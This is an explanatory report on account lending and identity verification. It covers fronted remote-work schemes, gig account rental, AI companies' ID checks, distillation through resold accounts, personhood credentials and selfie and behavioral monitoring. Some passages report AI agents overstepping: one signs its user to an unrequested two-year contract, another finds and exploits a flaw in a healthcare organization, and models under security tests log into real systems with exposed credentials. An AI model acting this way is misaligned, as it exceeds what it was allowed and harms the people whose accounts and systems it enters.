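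The overseas workers contacted the men, wrote résumés in their names that listed false experience, and applied for jobs at US companies. The men helped them through the companies' vetting, which included video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Travis and Salazar took drug tests on the workers' behalf. The workers also used the men's names to open bank accounts for the salaries. When a company sent a laptop, the man it thought it had hired installed remote-access software so the work appeared to come from his home.

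Fingerprints and urine are much harder to forge than a driver's license, so these checks could have caught a stranger using Travis's stolen papers. But a drug test that Travis takes can show only that he is sober. It gives no information about the man who will write the code.

The men received less than 5 percent of the roughly $1.28 million that the companies paid in salaries, most of which went overseas. Travis received at least $51,397, Salazar $4,500 and Phagnasay $3,450. (The court ordered each man to forfeit several times what he had received.) An employer that looks for lenders among people with suddenly large incomes would probably have missed Salazar and Phagnasay.

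### Laptop farms built on stolen identities

A laptop farm is a house or office where someone keeps employers' laptops running so that remote workers abroad can use them and appear to be in the country. The largest recent laptop farm prosecutions involve stolen identities. In April 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced sentences of 108 months for Kejia Wang and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang. From about 2021 to October 2024, they and their partners used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. Some were attached to switches that let a remote user control them.

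Gerut (2026) reports in *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions* that the group took the 80 Americans' details from background-check databases without their knowledge and forged California driver's licenses with the North Koreans' own photographs. An employer could have stopped the hire by comparing the photograph on such a license with the one in the state's files, but the same check would have cleared Vong.

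But the two kinds of case look alike to an employer's IT department. Vong's laptop ran remote-access software, so it worked like a laptop farm with a single machine. The signals that reveal a farm, such as a remote-control tool or a switch on the keyboard port, show that the operator is elsewhere, but not whether the person named on the payroll is a victim or an accomplice.

Checking the named person's ID face to face may not establish who controls an account either. Gerut describes a trap that security researchers set in 2024, using a front company that advertised technology jobs. One applicant said he lived in Austin, Texas, but on video calls he seemed to know nothing about the state. The researchers told him to come in for an identity check, expecting him to disappear. Instead, a different young man arrived, presented his own government-issued ID, signed the paperwork and passed. Fortune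 identifies him only as David. Michael Barnhart, one of the researchers, said they had assumed the identity was stolen until David arrived.

According to Barnhart, when the company tried to ship David a laptop, he asked for it to go to Minnesota, where a man named Aaron accepted it under David's name. Barnhart said the researchers could see from the laptop's data that someone was running it there. David told Fortune that he had never accepted a laptop for anyone and that someone had stolen his identity. He said his tax records showed about ten jobs he had never held, going back to when he was 19, and that he had reported this to the tax authorities. Aaron denied knowing anything about it. Barnhart did not know of any law enforcement action against either man.

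Both versions could be partly true. A student might agree to spend one afternoon showing his license at an office and never learn that the same people were using his name elsewhere. Barnhart says that identities continue to be used after the person has stopped taking part. In the winter of 2026, a colleague of his found David and Aaron listed as board members of an employment company that he describes as a front. A person can lend his identity in 2024 and have it used without his consent by 2026, with no change in the records, so an investigator needs to ask whether he agreed to each action.

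More than one person can also be behind the account holder. According to the FBI announcement that Greig quotes, North Korean workers increasingly win a job and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. The account may then be in the name of a man in Texas while someone in China controls it and someone in Lagos does the work. In one week in September 2026, federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. These figures don't show how many lenders there were, because a single home can hold dozens of laptops and, as the Wang case shows, the names on them may be stolen.

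### What workers tell surveys

The estimate closest to a global rate for shared accounts comes from a study of how many people work through freelancing platforms such as Upwork. In *How many online workers are there in the world?*, Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) counted registered profiles, then used earlier surveys of online workers, including some by the International Labour Organization, to correct for profiles used by several people.

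Workers answered three survey questions. Two were about whether, in the past seven days, they had hired people in their local area, or family or friends, to do online work that came from a client. The third was whether they had ever done platform work through an account that belonged to someone else or that several people shared. Twenty-one percent said yes to one of the three, with an error band of 18 to 24 percent. Kässi and colleagues assumed at most two workers per account and multiplied their estimate of workers by 1.21.

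That is a reasonable rough correction for a head count but a poor measure of account lending. A translator who paid her cousin to draft a text and uploaded it herself would answer yes, even though her cousin never saw the account. A man who borrowed someone's profile once, six years ago, would also answer yes, as a borrower. Someone who rented out a profile and did no work through it might truthfully answer no to all three questions. The error band covers only sampling error. Kässi and colleagues warn that the figures come from "small opportunistic samples from limited countries" and that account sharing may vary a good deal by country and platform.

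A more recent survey asked directly about renting and selling accounts. TransUnion's *Nearly One in Three Millennial and Gen Z Gig Workers* (2026) reports that 25 percent of gig workers had rented out an account and 20 percent had sold one. Among Generation Z and millennials, 31 percent had rented one out, compared with 7 percent of baby boomers. Business Insider's *Nearly half of gig workers sell or share accounts for driving* adds that the survey covered 1,012 adults in August 2025 and that 45 percent had done neither.

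The "nearly half" in that headline appears to come from adding 25 and 20 percent. Some people may have done both, so the share who had done at least one could be anywhere from 25 to 45 percent. The sample also included people who had recently quit gig work or were about to start it, and the work ranged from driving to caregiving and digital freelancing. The checks on a caregiver's profile differ from those on an Uber account. TransUnion sells identity verification to gig platforms and promotes it in the same announcement. The figures may still be right, but a buyer of such a product has reason to read the survey questions.

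Workplace surveys have similar problems. Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (May 2026) has a title that the survey does not support. The 13 percent are employees who had sold their login to a former colleague in the past 12 months or who knew someone who had. If 12 colleagues know about one person's sale, that sale can produce 13 yeses. Infosecurity Magazine's *One in Eight Workers Has Sold Their Corporate Logins* repeats the claim in its headline but gives the correct wording in its text, along with the sample, which was 2,000 UK employees at companies with at least 1,000 staff.

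The same survey found that 13 percent of respondents thought selling access was justifiable, as did 43 percent of top executives and 81 percent of business owners. A sample of people employed at large companies presumably includes very few business owners, so the last figure may be based on only a few answers. Because the survey concerns sales, it provides little evidence about the common practice of sharing passwords at work, or about families who share a bank login.

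### Test orders, advertisements and fraud reports

For *Who's really at your door?*, a 2026 CBS News investigation in California, journalists placed a series of delivery orders and compared each driver with the photograph in the app. One in four did not match. The *Weekly Roundup* from The Rideshare Guy, a news site for gig drivers, reports that this was two drivers out of eight, both working for DoorDash.

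Comparing a driver with the profile photo can wrongly flag a driver whose photo is old. It can also miss some renters, because account dealers make sure the profile picture and license plate in the app match the driver who will arrive, NBC Bay Area found. CBS News describes the accounts as "rented or stolen" because a reporter at the door can't tell which.

Advertisements show that a market for accounts exists, but not how large it is. The Tech Transparency Project found 80 Facebook groups that traded in driver accounts, with more than 800,000 members in total. Its researchers searched Facebook for "uber account", accepted the suggested search "uber account for rent" and counted 58 groups. They found 22 more through one administrator's network. As of April 1, 2025, Facebook had removed nine groups and 70 remained active in the trade.

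The 800,000 are memberships, so a person who joined ten groups counts ten times. Members include buyers, sellers, brokers, scammers and people who are just curious. The researchers did not contact any sellers and could not inspect the accounts on offer, so they could not tell how many advertisements led to a working account. The count does show that anyone can find a seller by typing part of a search phrase, but it doesn't measure what share of drivers rent accounts.

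Banks and other firms reported more than 13,000 money-mule cases to Cifas in the first half of 2026, up 69 percent on the same period of 2025, according to *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). People under 30 made up 57 percent of the cases, and people under 21 made up 17 percent. These figures are unusually relevant because most fraud statistics mix lent accounts with stolen ones, while Cifas separates mule cases from identity fraud and account takeover. It files them under "misuse of facility," its term for misuse of an account by the genuine account holder.

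Much of the 69 percent rise may reflect firms learning to use Cifas' new filing category for mules. The rise implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas reported more than 22,000 for the whole year, after introducing the category. If the two releases count the same thing, about 14,300 cases fell in the second half of 2025, slightly more than in early 2026. Cifas' director of intelligence attributes the overall rise in 2025 partly to better reporting. A case is a suspicion that a firm chose to file, so the figures omit mules that no bank noticed and could count one mule with accounts at three banks three times.

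### Why the figures don't combine

The online-worker estimate (21 percent), TransUnion's figure for renting (25 percent) and the CBS test result (25 percent) are close only by coincidence. Together, they don't show that about a quarter of accounts are controlled by someone other than the verified person.

Eight orders are too few to agree or disagree with anything. Suppose that a share p of all deliveries arrive with a driver who doesn't match, and that the eight orders were a random sample. The chance of finding two or more mismatches is

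1 − (1 − p)⁸ − 8p(1 − p)⁷

This equals 2.5 percent when p is about 3 percent, so a true rate much lower than that would make the CBS result very surprising. The chance of finding two or fewer is

(1 − p)⁸ + 8p(1 − p)⁷ + 28p²(1 − p)⁶

This equals 2.5 percent when p is about 65 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from 3 to 65 percent. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the journalists did not draw their orders at random from all deliveries in California.

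The figures have different units, so a larger sample would not make them comparable. CBS counted deliveries, while TransUnion counted people who had ever rented out an account. If a platform has 1,000 accounts, 50 of them rented, and renters work three times as many hours as other couriers, then 5 percent of accounts are rented but they make about 14 percent of the deliveries. If holders tend to rent out their accounts for a few months and then stop, the share who have ever done so would also be higher than 5 percent. All of these percentages would be correct, but averaging them would not produce a meaningful figure.

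Cifas' cases and the Facebook memberships are counts without a total to compare them with. So is the figure of at least 14,000 trips with unauthorized drivers that London's transport authority cited when it temporarily took away Uber's license in 2019. Without the total number of trips over the same period, we can't tell how common these trips were.

### What a sound audit would sample

For couriers and drivers, an auditor should randomly sample trips from a full list of those a platform dispatched in a given month, across cities, hours and vehicle types. This requires the platform's cooperation or a regulator's order, since customers who place test orders see only their own neighborhoods. If someone other than the verified person makes around 5 percent of trips, the auditor needs a sample of roughly 1,800 to measure that rate to within one percentage point, and more if the same drivers appear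 repeatedly.

At each trip, the auditor should compare the driver's license with the name on the account, rather than the driver's face with the picture in the app. Officers at Los Angeles International Airport already do this, according to NBC Bay Area, by checking the license against the waybill screen in the driver's app, which names the account holder. A driver using someone else's account fails this test even if a dealer has replaced the profile picture, but would pass with a good forged license.

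The auditor then has to contact the person named on each mismatched account, because a mismatch could mean renting, a sale, a stolen identity or an authorized substitute. The auditor should report each of these outcomes separately, and also report the drivers who refused to show a license or drove away, since leaving them out would make the platform's results look better than they are. A second random sample, drawn from accounts instead of trips, would show how many account holders are involved as well as how many deliveries.

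An inspection like this identifies the operator. It would pass a courier who drives under his own name but hands his earnings to someone who tells him when to work. Bank accounts have no equivalent inspection, because nobody meets the operator in person. The auditor would have to ask the holders, who have reason to lie. Survey researchers partly solve this problem by having each respondent privately flip a coin, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was prompted by the coin or the question, but researchers can estimate the rate from the total. If 54 percent of 2,000 bank customers said yes to "Does someone else decide what this account does?", the true share would be about 8 percent, give or take 4 points.

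## When the account is directed by an AI agent

A man who rents three courier accounts can still make only one delivery at a time. That limits how many accounts he can use, and an inspector can find him at the wheel. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal and chooses its steps as it goes, has no such limit. If running an account takes ten minutes a day, a person working eight hours can run 48 accounts, while copies of an agent can run 48,000, day and night, if someone pays for the computing. The supply of verified names then limits the number of accounts.

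An agent can also take over decisions. The son's program that paid suppliers every Friday was only an operator, because he had already decided whom to pay. If he tells an agent to keep the suppliers from complaining, the agent decides which of them to pay and when, so it is both operator and controller. But nobody can fine an agent, so anyone assigning responsibility has to identify who set the goal as well as who chose the action.

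An AI agent can take steps that the person directing it never specified. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports an analyst's account, from the security firm CrowdStrike, of an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the agent for a way in, without telling it how to look. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

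Even an honest account holder may not keep track of what her agent does. If it takes 600 actions a day and she needs ten seconds to read about each, reading about them all takes 100 minutes, which may be longer than the job took her before she used the agent. Asking her to approve every action helps only if she reads what she is approving.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest case, the retired mother tells her bank that an agent will pay her bills, and the bank allows it. If the bank can record the agent's authority, it can distinguish the agent's payments from her own in its logs. If she just gives the agent her password, the bank sees a normal login by a verified customer, as it did when her son had her phone.

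An agent can also exceed its instructions. The mother asks hers to look for a cheaper electricity tariff, and it signs her up for a two-year contract. Her identity is genuine and she hasn't lent the account to anyone, but she didn't choose the contract. The bank or the electricity company can't easily tell her from a customer who regrets a purchase and blames the software, unless someone kept a copy of her request.

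Some agents go beyond the accounts they were given. In the summer of 2026, AI models that four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) were putting through security tests got into real-world systems, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). They mostly used basic methods, such as logging in with credentials that someone had left exposed. An agent that logs in with a credential it has found acts in the name of the account holder, who may not know the agent exists.

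Fronting is the arrangement closest to the North Korean cases. Someone takes money to open an account, or to be its public face, for an agent that another person runs. The name and the documents are real, as Minh Vong's were, but software does the work that John Doe did from Shenyang. Doe's working hours limited how many names he could use. A person running agents could use far more, which may raise the demand for people willing to front. The person fronting may know even less than Vong did, since a contact they know only through text messages could be a program.

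Resale concerns accounts at the AI companies themselves. Someone opens an account, passing an identity check if the company requires one, and sells strangers the use of it. The buyers decide what the model does, but the company sees one customer. If 200 strangers share the account, an investigator who knows the name on it still has 200 candidates, and perhaps only the reseller's records to tell them apart.

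Resale can also lengthen an investigation that starts outside the AI company. If a buyer uses the model to run an agent that moves money at a bank, the bank has to trace the payment to the agent, the agent to an account at the AI company, and that account to the buyer. Even if the AI company has a correct name on file, it is the reseller's name, and the bank still has to find the buyer.

### How AI companies check their users

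Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks only some users to prove who they are. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists the triggers: using certain capabilities, routine platform integrity checks, and other safety or compliance measures. It does not name the capabilities. The user needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital driver's licenses do not count. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

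Anthropic introduces its identity check by writing that responsibility for powerful technology "starts with knowing who is using it," but it describes its use of the data more narrowly, as to "confirm who you are." A selfie confirms who answered the verification request. Because the request can come after sign-up, it could expose someone who bought an account outright, but not a reseller who verified the account in her own name.

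According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may require an identity check, a business check or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programs. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the model directly.) Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also occasionally asks ordinary users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, and it makes no exceptions.

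The business check addresses control somewhat more directly. OpenAI asks for accurate information about the organization's activities or its intended use of the service. The person completing the check must also show, if asked, that they are authorized to do so. OpenAI can compare the answers with later activity, as a bank compares transactions with a customer's profile. But the customer supplies the answers, and a person's authority to complete the check does not show which employee or program is sending requests months later.

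OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organization, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. Where verification is compulsory, this rule makes it harder to accumulate accounts with one passport, but it does not limit how many people use each account. Many developers buy API access to build products for other people, so an account that sends requests from hundreds of strangers may belong to a reseller or to the developer of a successful app.

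In its consumer terms, Anthropic forbids users from sharing their login, API key or other credentials, or making the account available to anyone else, and holds them responsible for everything that happens under it. In its terms for US government buyers, Anthropic forbids resale without its express approval. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces another clause, which makes users responsible for the "Actions" that Claude takes on their behalf, such as operating software.

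A user who lets Claude order timber and a user who lets a cousin log in to Claude are both answerable to Anthropic for the result, although only the second has broken the rule on sharing. The clause that makes them answerable assigns responsibility in Abadi's sense and gives Anthropic grounds to close the account, but it doesn't help Anthropic discover the cousin. How far the clause would bind a court, or protect someone the agent harmed, is a separate legal question.

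### Resold access to AI models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it.

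These services spread their traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed an AI company's distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a single account could carry instructions from both.

The averages help explain why looking at accounts one by one doesn't work well. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach without breaking any rule. But the exchanges were spread unevenly, and Moonshot had over 3.4 million through what Anthropic calls "hundreds" of accounts, so those must have averaged at least 3,400.

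Anthropic detected and traced the campaigns without relying on the names on the accounts. It compared accounts and found near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then used data attached to requests to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched the Moonshot data to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

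Outsiders cannot check these attributions, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying data. It was also accusing competitors while arguing for export controls. The number of accounts is less likely to be wrong than the attributions, but Anthropic does not break it down to show how many accounts were lent. "Fraudulent" could cover invented names, stolen names and real customers who sold their access. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which were the most often exploited routes. Tighter verification should stop someone who invents a university, but a real student could still pass it and then sell her login.

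Hackers also buy resold access to AI models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson reports that NCSC officials attributed the attackers' speed and low costs to automated hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Security testers originally built these frameworks to probe their clients' defenses.

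Identity checks affect those two sources of AI differently. An attacker can run an open model on his own computer, so there may be no account to verify. An attacker who goes through a reseller does use an account, but the identity check was on someone else. The officials did not say how many attacks used each source, so it is hard to know how much a crackdown on resale would achieve. Underground markets also sell hacking as a finished service, along with models whose safety restrictions someone has removed, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). A customer who buys the finished service needs no AI account.

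The NCSC, whose advice focuses on the targets, believes that the attackers exploit known weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones may be quieter. A company can notice and block such an attack without learning who ordered it.

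### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. In early 2026 it reported 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security firm Wiz then found that a configuration mistake had exposed the site's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database linked those agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

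Reaching such a ratio took no special skill. Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a short script could have created millions. The agents may also have been spread very unevenly among the owners. If one owner had registered 500,000, for example, the others would have averaged about 59. The 17,000 figure counts owner accounts in a database, and nobody had checked the owners' identity documents, so the number of people could be smaller.

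On most websites, the concern is that a program is posing as a person, but visitors to Moltbook wanted to know whether a person was posing as a program. Wiz reports that the site let people post under the label of an AI agent and had no way to distinguish an agent from "a human with a script."

For a while, the owner's name was weak evidence too. The open database contained every agent's access token, and anyone with a token could post as that agent. Wiz was also able to change existing posts. A message under an agent's name from that period might have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger, so knowing who owned the agent does not establish who wrote the message. *Lessons from Moltbook*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, links weak verification and key-handling mistakes to large-scale impersonation.

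### Counting people without naming them

One response to mass registration is to limit how many accounts each person can have. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this without collecting names. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. It is related to Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's anonymous credentials.

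A person enrolls with an issuer, such as a state that gives one credential to each holder of a tax number. The issuer checks that the applicant exists and has not enrolled before, then sends the credential to her phone. When she joins a website, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that she has a valid credential not yet used there, which reveals nothing else. The site identifies her by a pseudonym that works only there. Neither the issuer nor another site can connect the pseudonym to her, even if they pool their records.

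Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can shut a person out. A person could therefore hold more than one credential. If a site accepts m issuers and allows k accounts per credential, each person can open at most m × k accounts. Three issuers and two accounts per credential would allow six. Under that limit, Moltbook's 17,000 owners, if they were all different people, could have registered at most 102,000 agents, and reaching 1.5 million would have taken at least 250,000 people.

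Proponents argue that many online abuses, such as fake grassroots campaigns or returning under a new name after a ban, are worthwhile only if one person can appear as hundreds. Adler and colleagues also extend the idea of the credential to agents. An agent could show that a real person stands behind it. If the agent did harm that this person failed to put right, the site could suspend the credential, and the person couldn't vouch for another agent there for some time. Adler and colleagues expect this to work even if vouching is voluntary, because people with good intentions will want to vouch for their agents, which will make agents nobody vouches for look suspicious.

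The paper concedes that the credential doesn't show who directs an account. Someone could verify a single dating profile and hand it to an AI that runs a romance scam, though the paper argues that a scammer with one profile does less damage than a scammer with hundreds. It also acknowledges that a site "may have a difficult time" noticing a handover after sign-up, and suggests looking for signs such as activity at all hours. That check would catch some agents, but it would also flag couples who share a login and work different shifts.

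The threat of suspension is also weaker when people lend their credentials for money, because it deters only those who want to keep using the site. A woman who has no interest in an online marketplace loses nothing if it suspends her. Because sites can't link her pseudonyms, the suspension doesn't affect her access to other sites, and she could rent out her place on one after another. As with the earlier anonymous credentials, the privacy that makes the credential acceptable also makes it safer to lend.

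If one credential can open unlimited accounts on a site, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, in which people verify accounts and pass them to AI-powered users. They compare these farms to the existing trade in which people solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, for a fraction of a cent each. Capping the number of accounts per credential makes farming more expensive, because every few accounts require another person. If people rented out credentials for $10 each and each credential opened one account, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $200,000. A fraudster who earns $50 per account would still profit at that price, but a spammer who earns $2 would lose money.

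The price is therefore what matters, and related markets suggest that it could be low. Adler and colleagues note that dealers already sell photographs of people holding up their passports. They also cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, though a range that wide leaves the size of the market very uncertain. People on Facebook rent out verified courier accounts for about $115 a month. The proxy network that Anthropic found shows that one organization can manage 20,000 accounts at once, however it got them.

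Adler and colleagues try to limit the lending of credentials by having them expire or requiring holders to verify themselves again at intervals. Like the face scans on courier accounts, these measures work better against theft and sale than against renting.

Several systems of this general kind already exist, though Adler and colleagues do not assess whether they meet the definition. The largest, Worldcoin, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena several thousand. The government of British Columbia issues a similar credential. Figures like these count enrollments, so they would include anyone who later stopped using the credential or sold it. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that led Worldcoin's initial development. The paper discloses the connection and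 says it endorses no particular system.

OpenAI also limits each individual to one verified account, but it requires a government ID, so the user is not anonymous to OpenAI. If something goes wrong, OpenAI can look up the person who verified the account and ask who was using it, and that person may know. A site that relies on a personhood credential can suspend a pseudonym, but it has nobody to ask. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing the person behind an agent requires identifying that person, and that the credential alone does not make this possible.

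## Checking again that the verified person is present

A service with a user's real name on file can check again that the named person is present. It can require a new login, compare a new selfie with the enrolled photo, track which devices use the account and where they are, or monitor how the user types, touches and moves. A login or selfie covers only one moment, while device tracking and behavior monitoring continue between checks. This matters most when the account holder is willing to help whoever is using the account.

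### Logging in again after a set time

NIST's guidelines, written by Temoshok and colleagues, require services to repeat authentication periodically to confirm that the account holder is still there and has not, for example, walked away without logging out. A new login is triggered by either an overall timeout, which runs from the last login, or an inactivity timeout, which runs from the user's last action. At authentication level 2, the guidelines recommend an overall limit of 24 hours and an inactivity limit of one hour. At level 3, they require a new login at least every 12 hours and recommend an inactivity limit of 15 minutes. A level 2 user who has reached only the inactivity limit can resume with a password or a biometric alone, while a level 3 user has to present both authentication factors again.

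Requiring a new login after a period of inactivity protects an unlocked computer from a passerby. It does not stop the retired mother's son, who has her phone and PIN and can log in whenever the bank asks. He also resets the inactivity timer whenever he uses the account, because anyone's activity counts. A PIN is either right or wrong, so this check does not have the kind of error rate that face recognition has.

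Single sign-on, in which one organization handles logins for another, can weaken the check further. When a service asks for a new login, the user's session with the login provider may still be open. Temoshok and colleagues point out that the provider can then vouch for the user again without asking whoever is present to log in.

A bank could require a fingerprint instead of a PIN. But the phone usually makes the comparison itself and reports only that an enrolled finger matched, and the son may have enrolled his own. Temoshok and colleagues prefer comparison on the device because a central system can be attacked on a larger scale. But central comparison is better for detecting account lending, because the service can check the new sample against the one it collected at sign-up.

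### Comparing a fresh selfie with the enrolled face

Selfie checks on work platforms compare the person present with the person who was verified. The app prompts a courier to look into the camera, and software tests whether the image shows a live person rather than a photograph or mask. It then converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those from the enrolled photo, and passes the courier if the similarity is above a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more strangers but also more genuine account holders.

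Temoshok and colleagues require that the software accept a stranger's face in at most 1 in 10,000 comparisons. They recommend that it reject the genuine person less than 5 percent of the time and accept fewer than 7 percent of attempts with a fake face. NIST sets these limits for government services, and error rates may be higher when a courier takes a selfie on a dark street. DoorDash and Deliveroo describe their own checks without giving measured error rates.

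The false match rate comes from tests on "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own faces to be matched against someone else's record. A person who willingly lends her account presents her own face to be matched against her own record, so a tester would count her pass as a correct match. The rate may also understate the risk when accounts are lent within families, since a man's brother is more likely than a stranger to look like him.

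The enrolled photo matters too. The North Korean workers who forged licenses with their own photographs would match themselves at every later check.

### What DoorDash, Uber and Deliveroo do

DoorDash, the American delivery company, began asking couriers for monthly selfies in 2023. By April 2024, it required more than 100,000 couriers a week to verify themselves again, according to DoorDash's *Our Commitment to Maintaining a Safe and Trusted Platform* (2024). The number had passed 150,000 by that December, when DoorDash (2024) announced tighter checks. It had previously checked couriers before or after a shift, and it now also checked some immediately after a delivery, so that they could not predict the checks. It also introduced a machine-learning model that triggers a selfie request when it detects login anomalies, suspicious activity, or inconsistent or repeated account details. A courier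 who fails cannot work until a human agent has reviewed the decision.

The 150,000 figure is two years old and doesn't measure how often each courier is checked. If a million couriers were active in a typical week, the average gap between checks would be almost seven weeks, while with 300,000 it would be two weeks.

DoorDash also reported that its monthly removals of "inauthentic" accounts had more than doubled in a year, and that it was blocking an average of 4,600 attempts by removed couriers to return each week. More removals could mean better detection, more account lending, or more checks. A count of the accounts that went undetected would help distinguish these explanations, but DoorDash would not estimate how many drivers use shared accounts, according to ABC News' *DoorDash steps up driver ID checks after traffic safety complaints*.

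Uber varies the timing of its selfie checks, which can come when a driver goes online or between trips. If the selfie does not match the verified profile photo, Uber temporarily blocks the account and may remove it after a review. According to Ridesharing Forum's *Uber Eats Newsroom Recap*, the company has also asked all its active US drivers and couriers to verify their identities again.

Deliveroo's policy director, Paul Bedford, told British MPs that riders must take a video selfie every day they log in (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Since April 2024, substitutes have also had to register, and Deliveroo compares their selfies with their own documents. Bedford said the aim was to "destroy that secondary market" in accounts.

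Deliveroo removed 105 riders between April 2024 and early 2025. *Deliveroo sacks over 100 riders in crackdown on illegal workers* quotes Bedford as saying they were removed because their substitutes had invalid right-to-work documents. The document check therefore caught these substitutes after they had come forward to register. The number is weak evidence about substitutes who never registered.

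Just Eat, a rival, was still checking monthly in June 2025, when it agreed with the British government to move to daily checks within 90 days. According to the announcement, *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*, earlier measures by the three main delivery companies had led to action on thousands of accounts, but abuse was continuing. The effort began voluntarily and now has legal backing. Croft (2026), in *Right to Work changes in new Home Office draft, coming 1 October*, describes rules extending right-to-work checks to gig, agency and contract workers. By late November, parcel companies were under closer scrutiny as a result, according to Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026).

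### Device and location signals

A courier's app can report which phone it is running on and the phone's location, network address and language settings. The platform uses these signals to learn what normal use looks like. It often responds to unusual use with a selfie check, so the signals help it decide whom to check.

André Ferraz, co-founder of the fraud-prevention company Incognia, gives two warning signs in Money's *How DoorDash and Uber Eats Are Fighting Back Against Couriers*: several phones using one account, and devices using it in places far apart. The second can be close to proof that two people have access. If one phone uses an account in Boston and another uses it in New York 20 minutes later, one person carrying both would have had to travel at about 570 miles per hour. The platform still has to rule out a faked location or a tablet left logged in at home.

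Deliveroo has added device checks to its daily selfies, according to The Independent's *MP urges takeaway firms to give rider data to Government*. Counting accounts per device can also expose a dealer who runs 30 accounts from one phone. NIST allows services to cap the number of accounts per device to prevent large-scale fraud.

A device signal can reveal that someone has lent out their account even if they would pass any selfie check, but only if the device, location or pattern of use changes. If the mother gives her son the phone she registered and he lives around the corner, the device is the same and the location is plausible. If a borrower has used the account since it opened, the platform already treats their activity as normal. In the North Korean cases, remote-access software made the work appear to come from the right house.

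Error rates are hard to establish because the platform rarely learns the truth about accounts it does not flag. A model trained on accounts that failed a selfie check is trained to recognize accounts whose holder could not be found. Accounts lent within a family may look different, and because their holders pass the check, they would enter the training data as examples of honest use. To measure how often the model detects willing lenders, a platform could recruit some couriers to lend their accounts for a few weeks and count how many it flags.

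### Recognition from typing, touch and movement

NIST defines "session monitoring", also called "continuous authentication", as the ongoing evaluation of a session. Besides devices and locations, it can use behavioral biometrics, such as typing speed, pressure on the screen, mouse movements or the angle at which someone holds a phone. The software records, for example, how long the user holds down each key and how long they take to press the next one. It builds a profile from early sessions, scores each new stretch of activity against it, and raises an alarm if the scores stay low.

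The software makes so many comparisons that it has to wait for several low scores before raising an alarm. Suppose it scores a user 60 times a day and wrongly finds a mismatch 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, 45 percent of honest users will have at least one mismatch each day. If the software waits for three in a row, only about 1 honest user in 17,000 will set off an alarm each day. Someone else using the account, who mismatches 70 percent of the time, would still set one off after about six scores on average. Real errors come in runs (someone with a bandaged thumb types oddly all day), so the true false-alarm rate would be higher.

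NIST sets no accuracy limit for session monitoring. Temoshok and colleagues do not let a service count signals from such monitoring as an authentication factor, and they require services that use them to assess whether they work and whether they harm some users. Developers usually test behavioral recognition by comparing each person's recordings with everyone else's, so these tests again measure how well the software detects impostors. That is less of a problem here than with selfies, because when the son takes back the phone after his mother's face scan, the software scores his behavior as it would a thief's.

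However, monitoring typing rhythm can only detect a change. If the son did most of the typing in the early sessions, the profile is his. Many systems also update a profile as the user's habits shift, so it may come to match a borrower who takes over gradually. When the mother types while her son dictates, the rhythm is hers. A program that sends its requests directly to the bank's servers produces no typing rhythm to check.

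### How many flags are right

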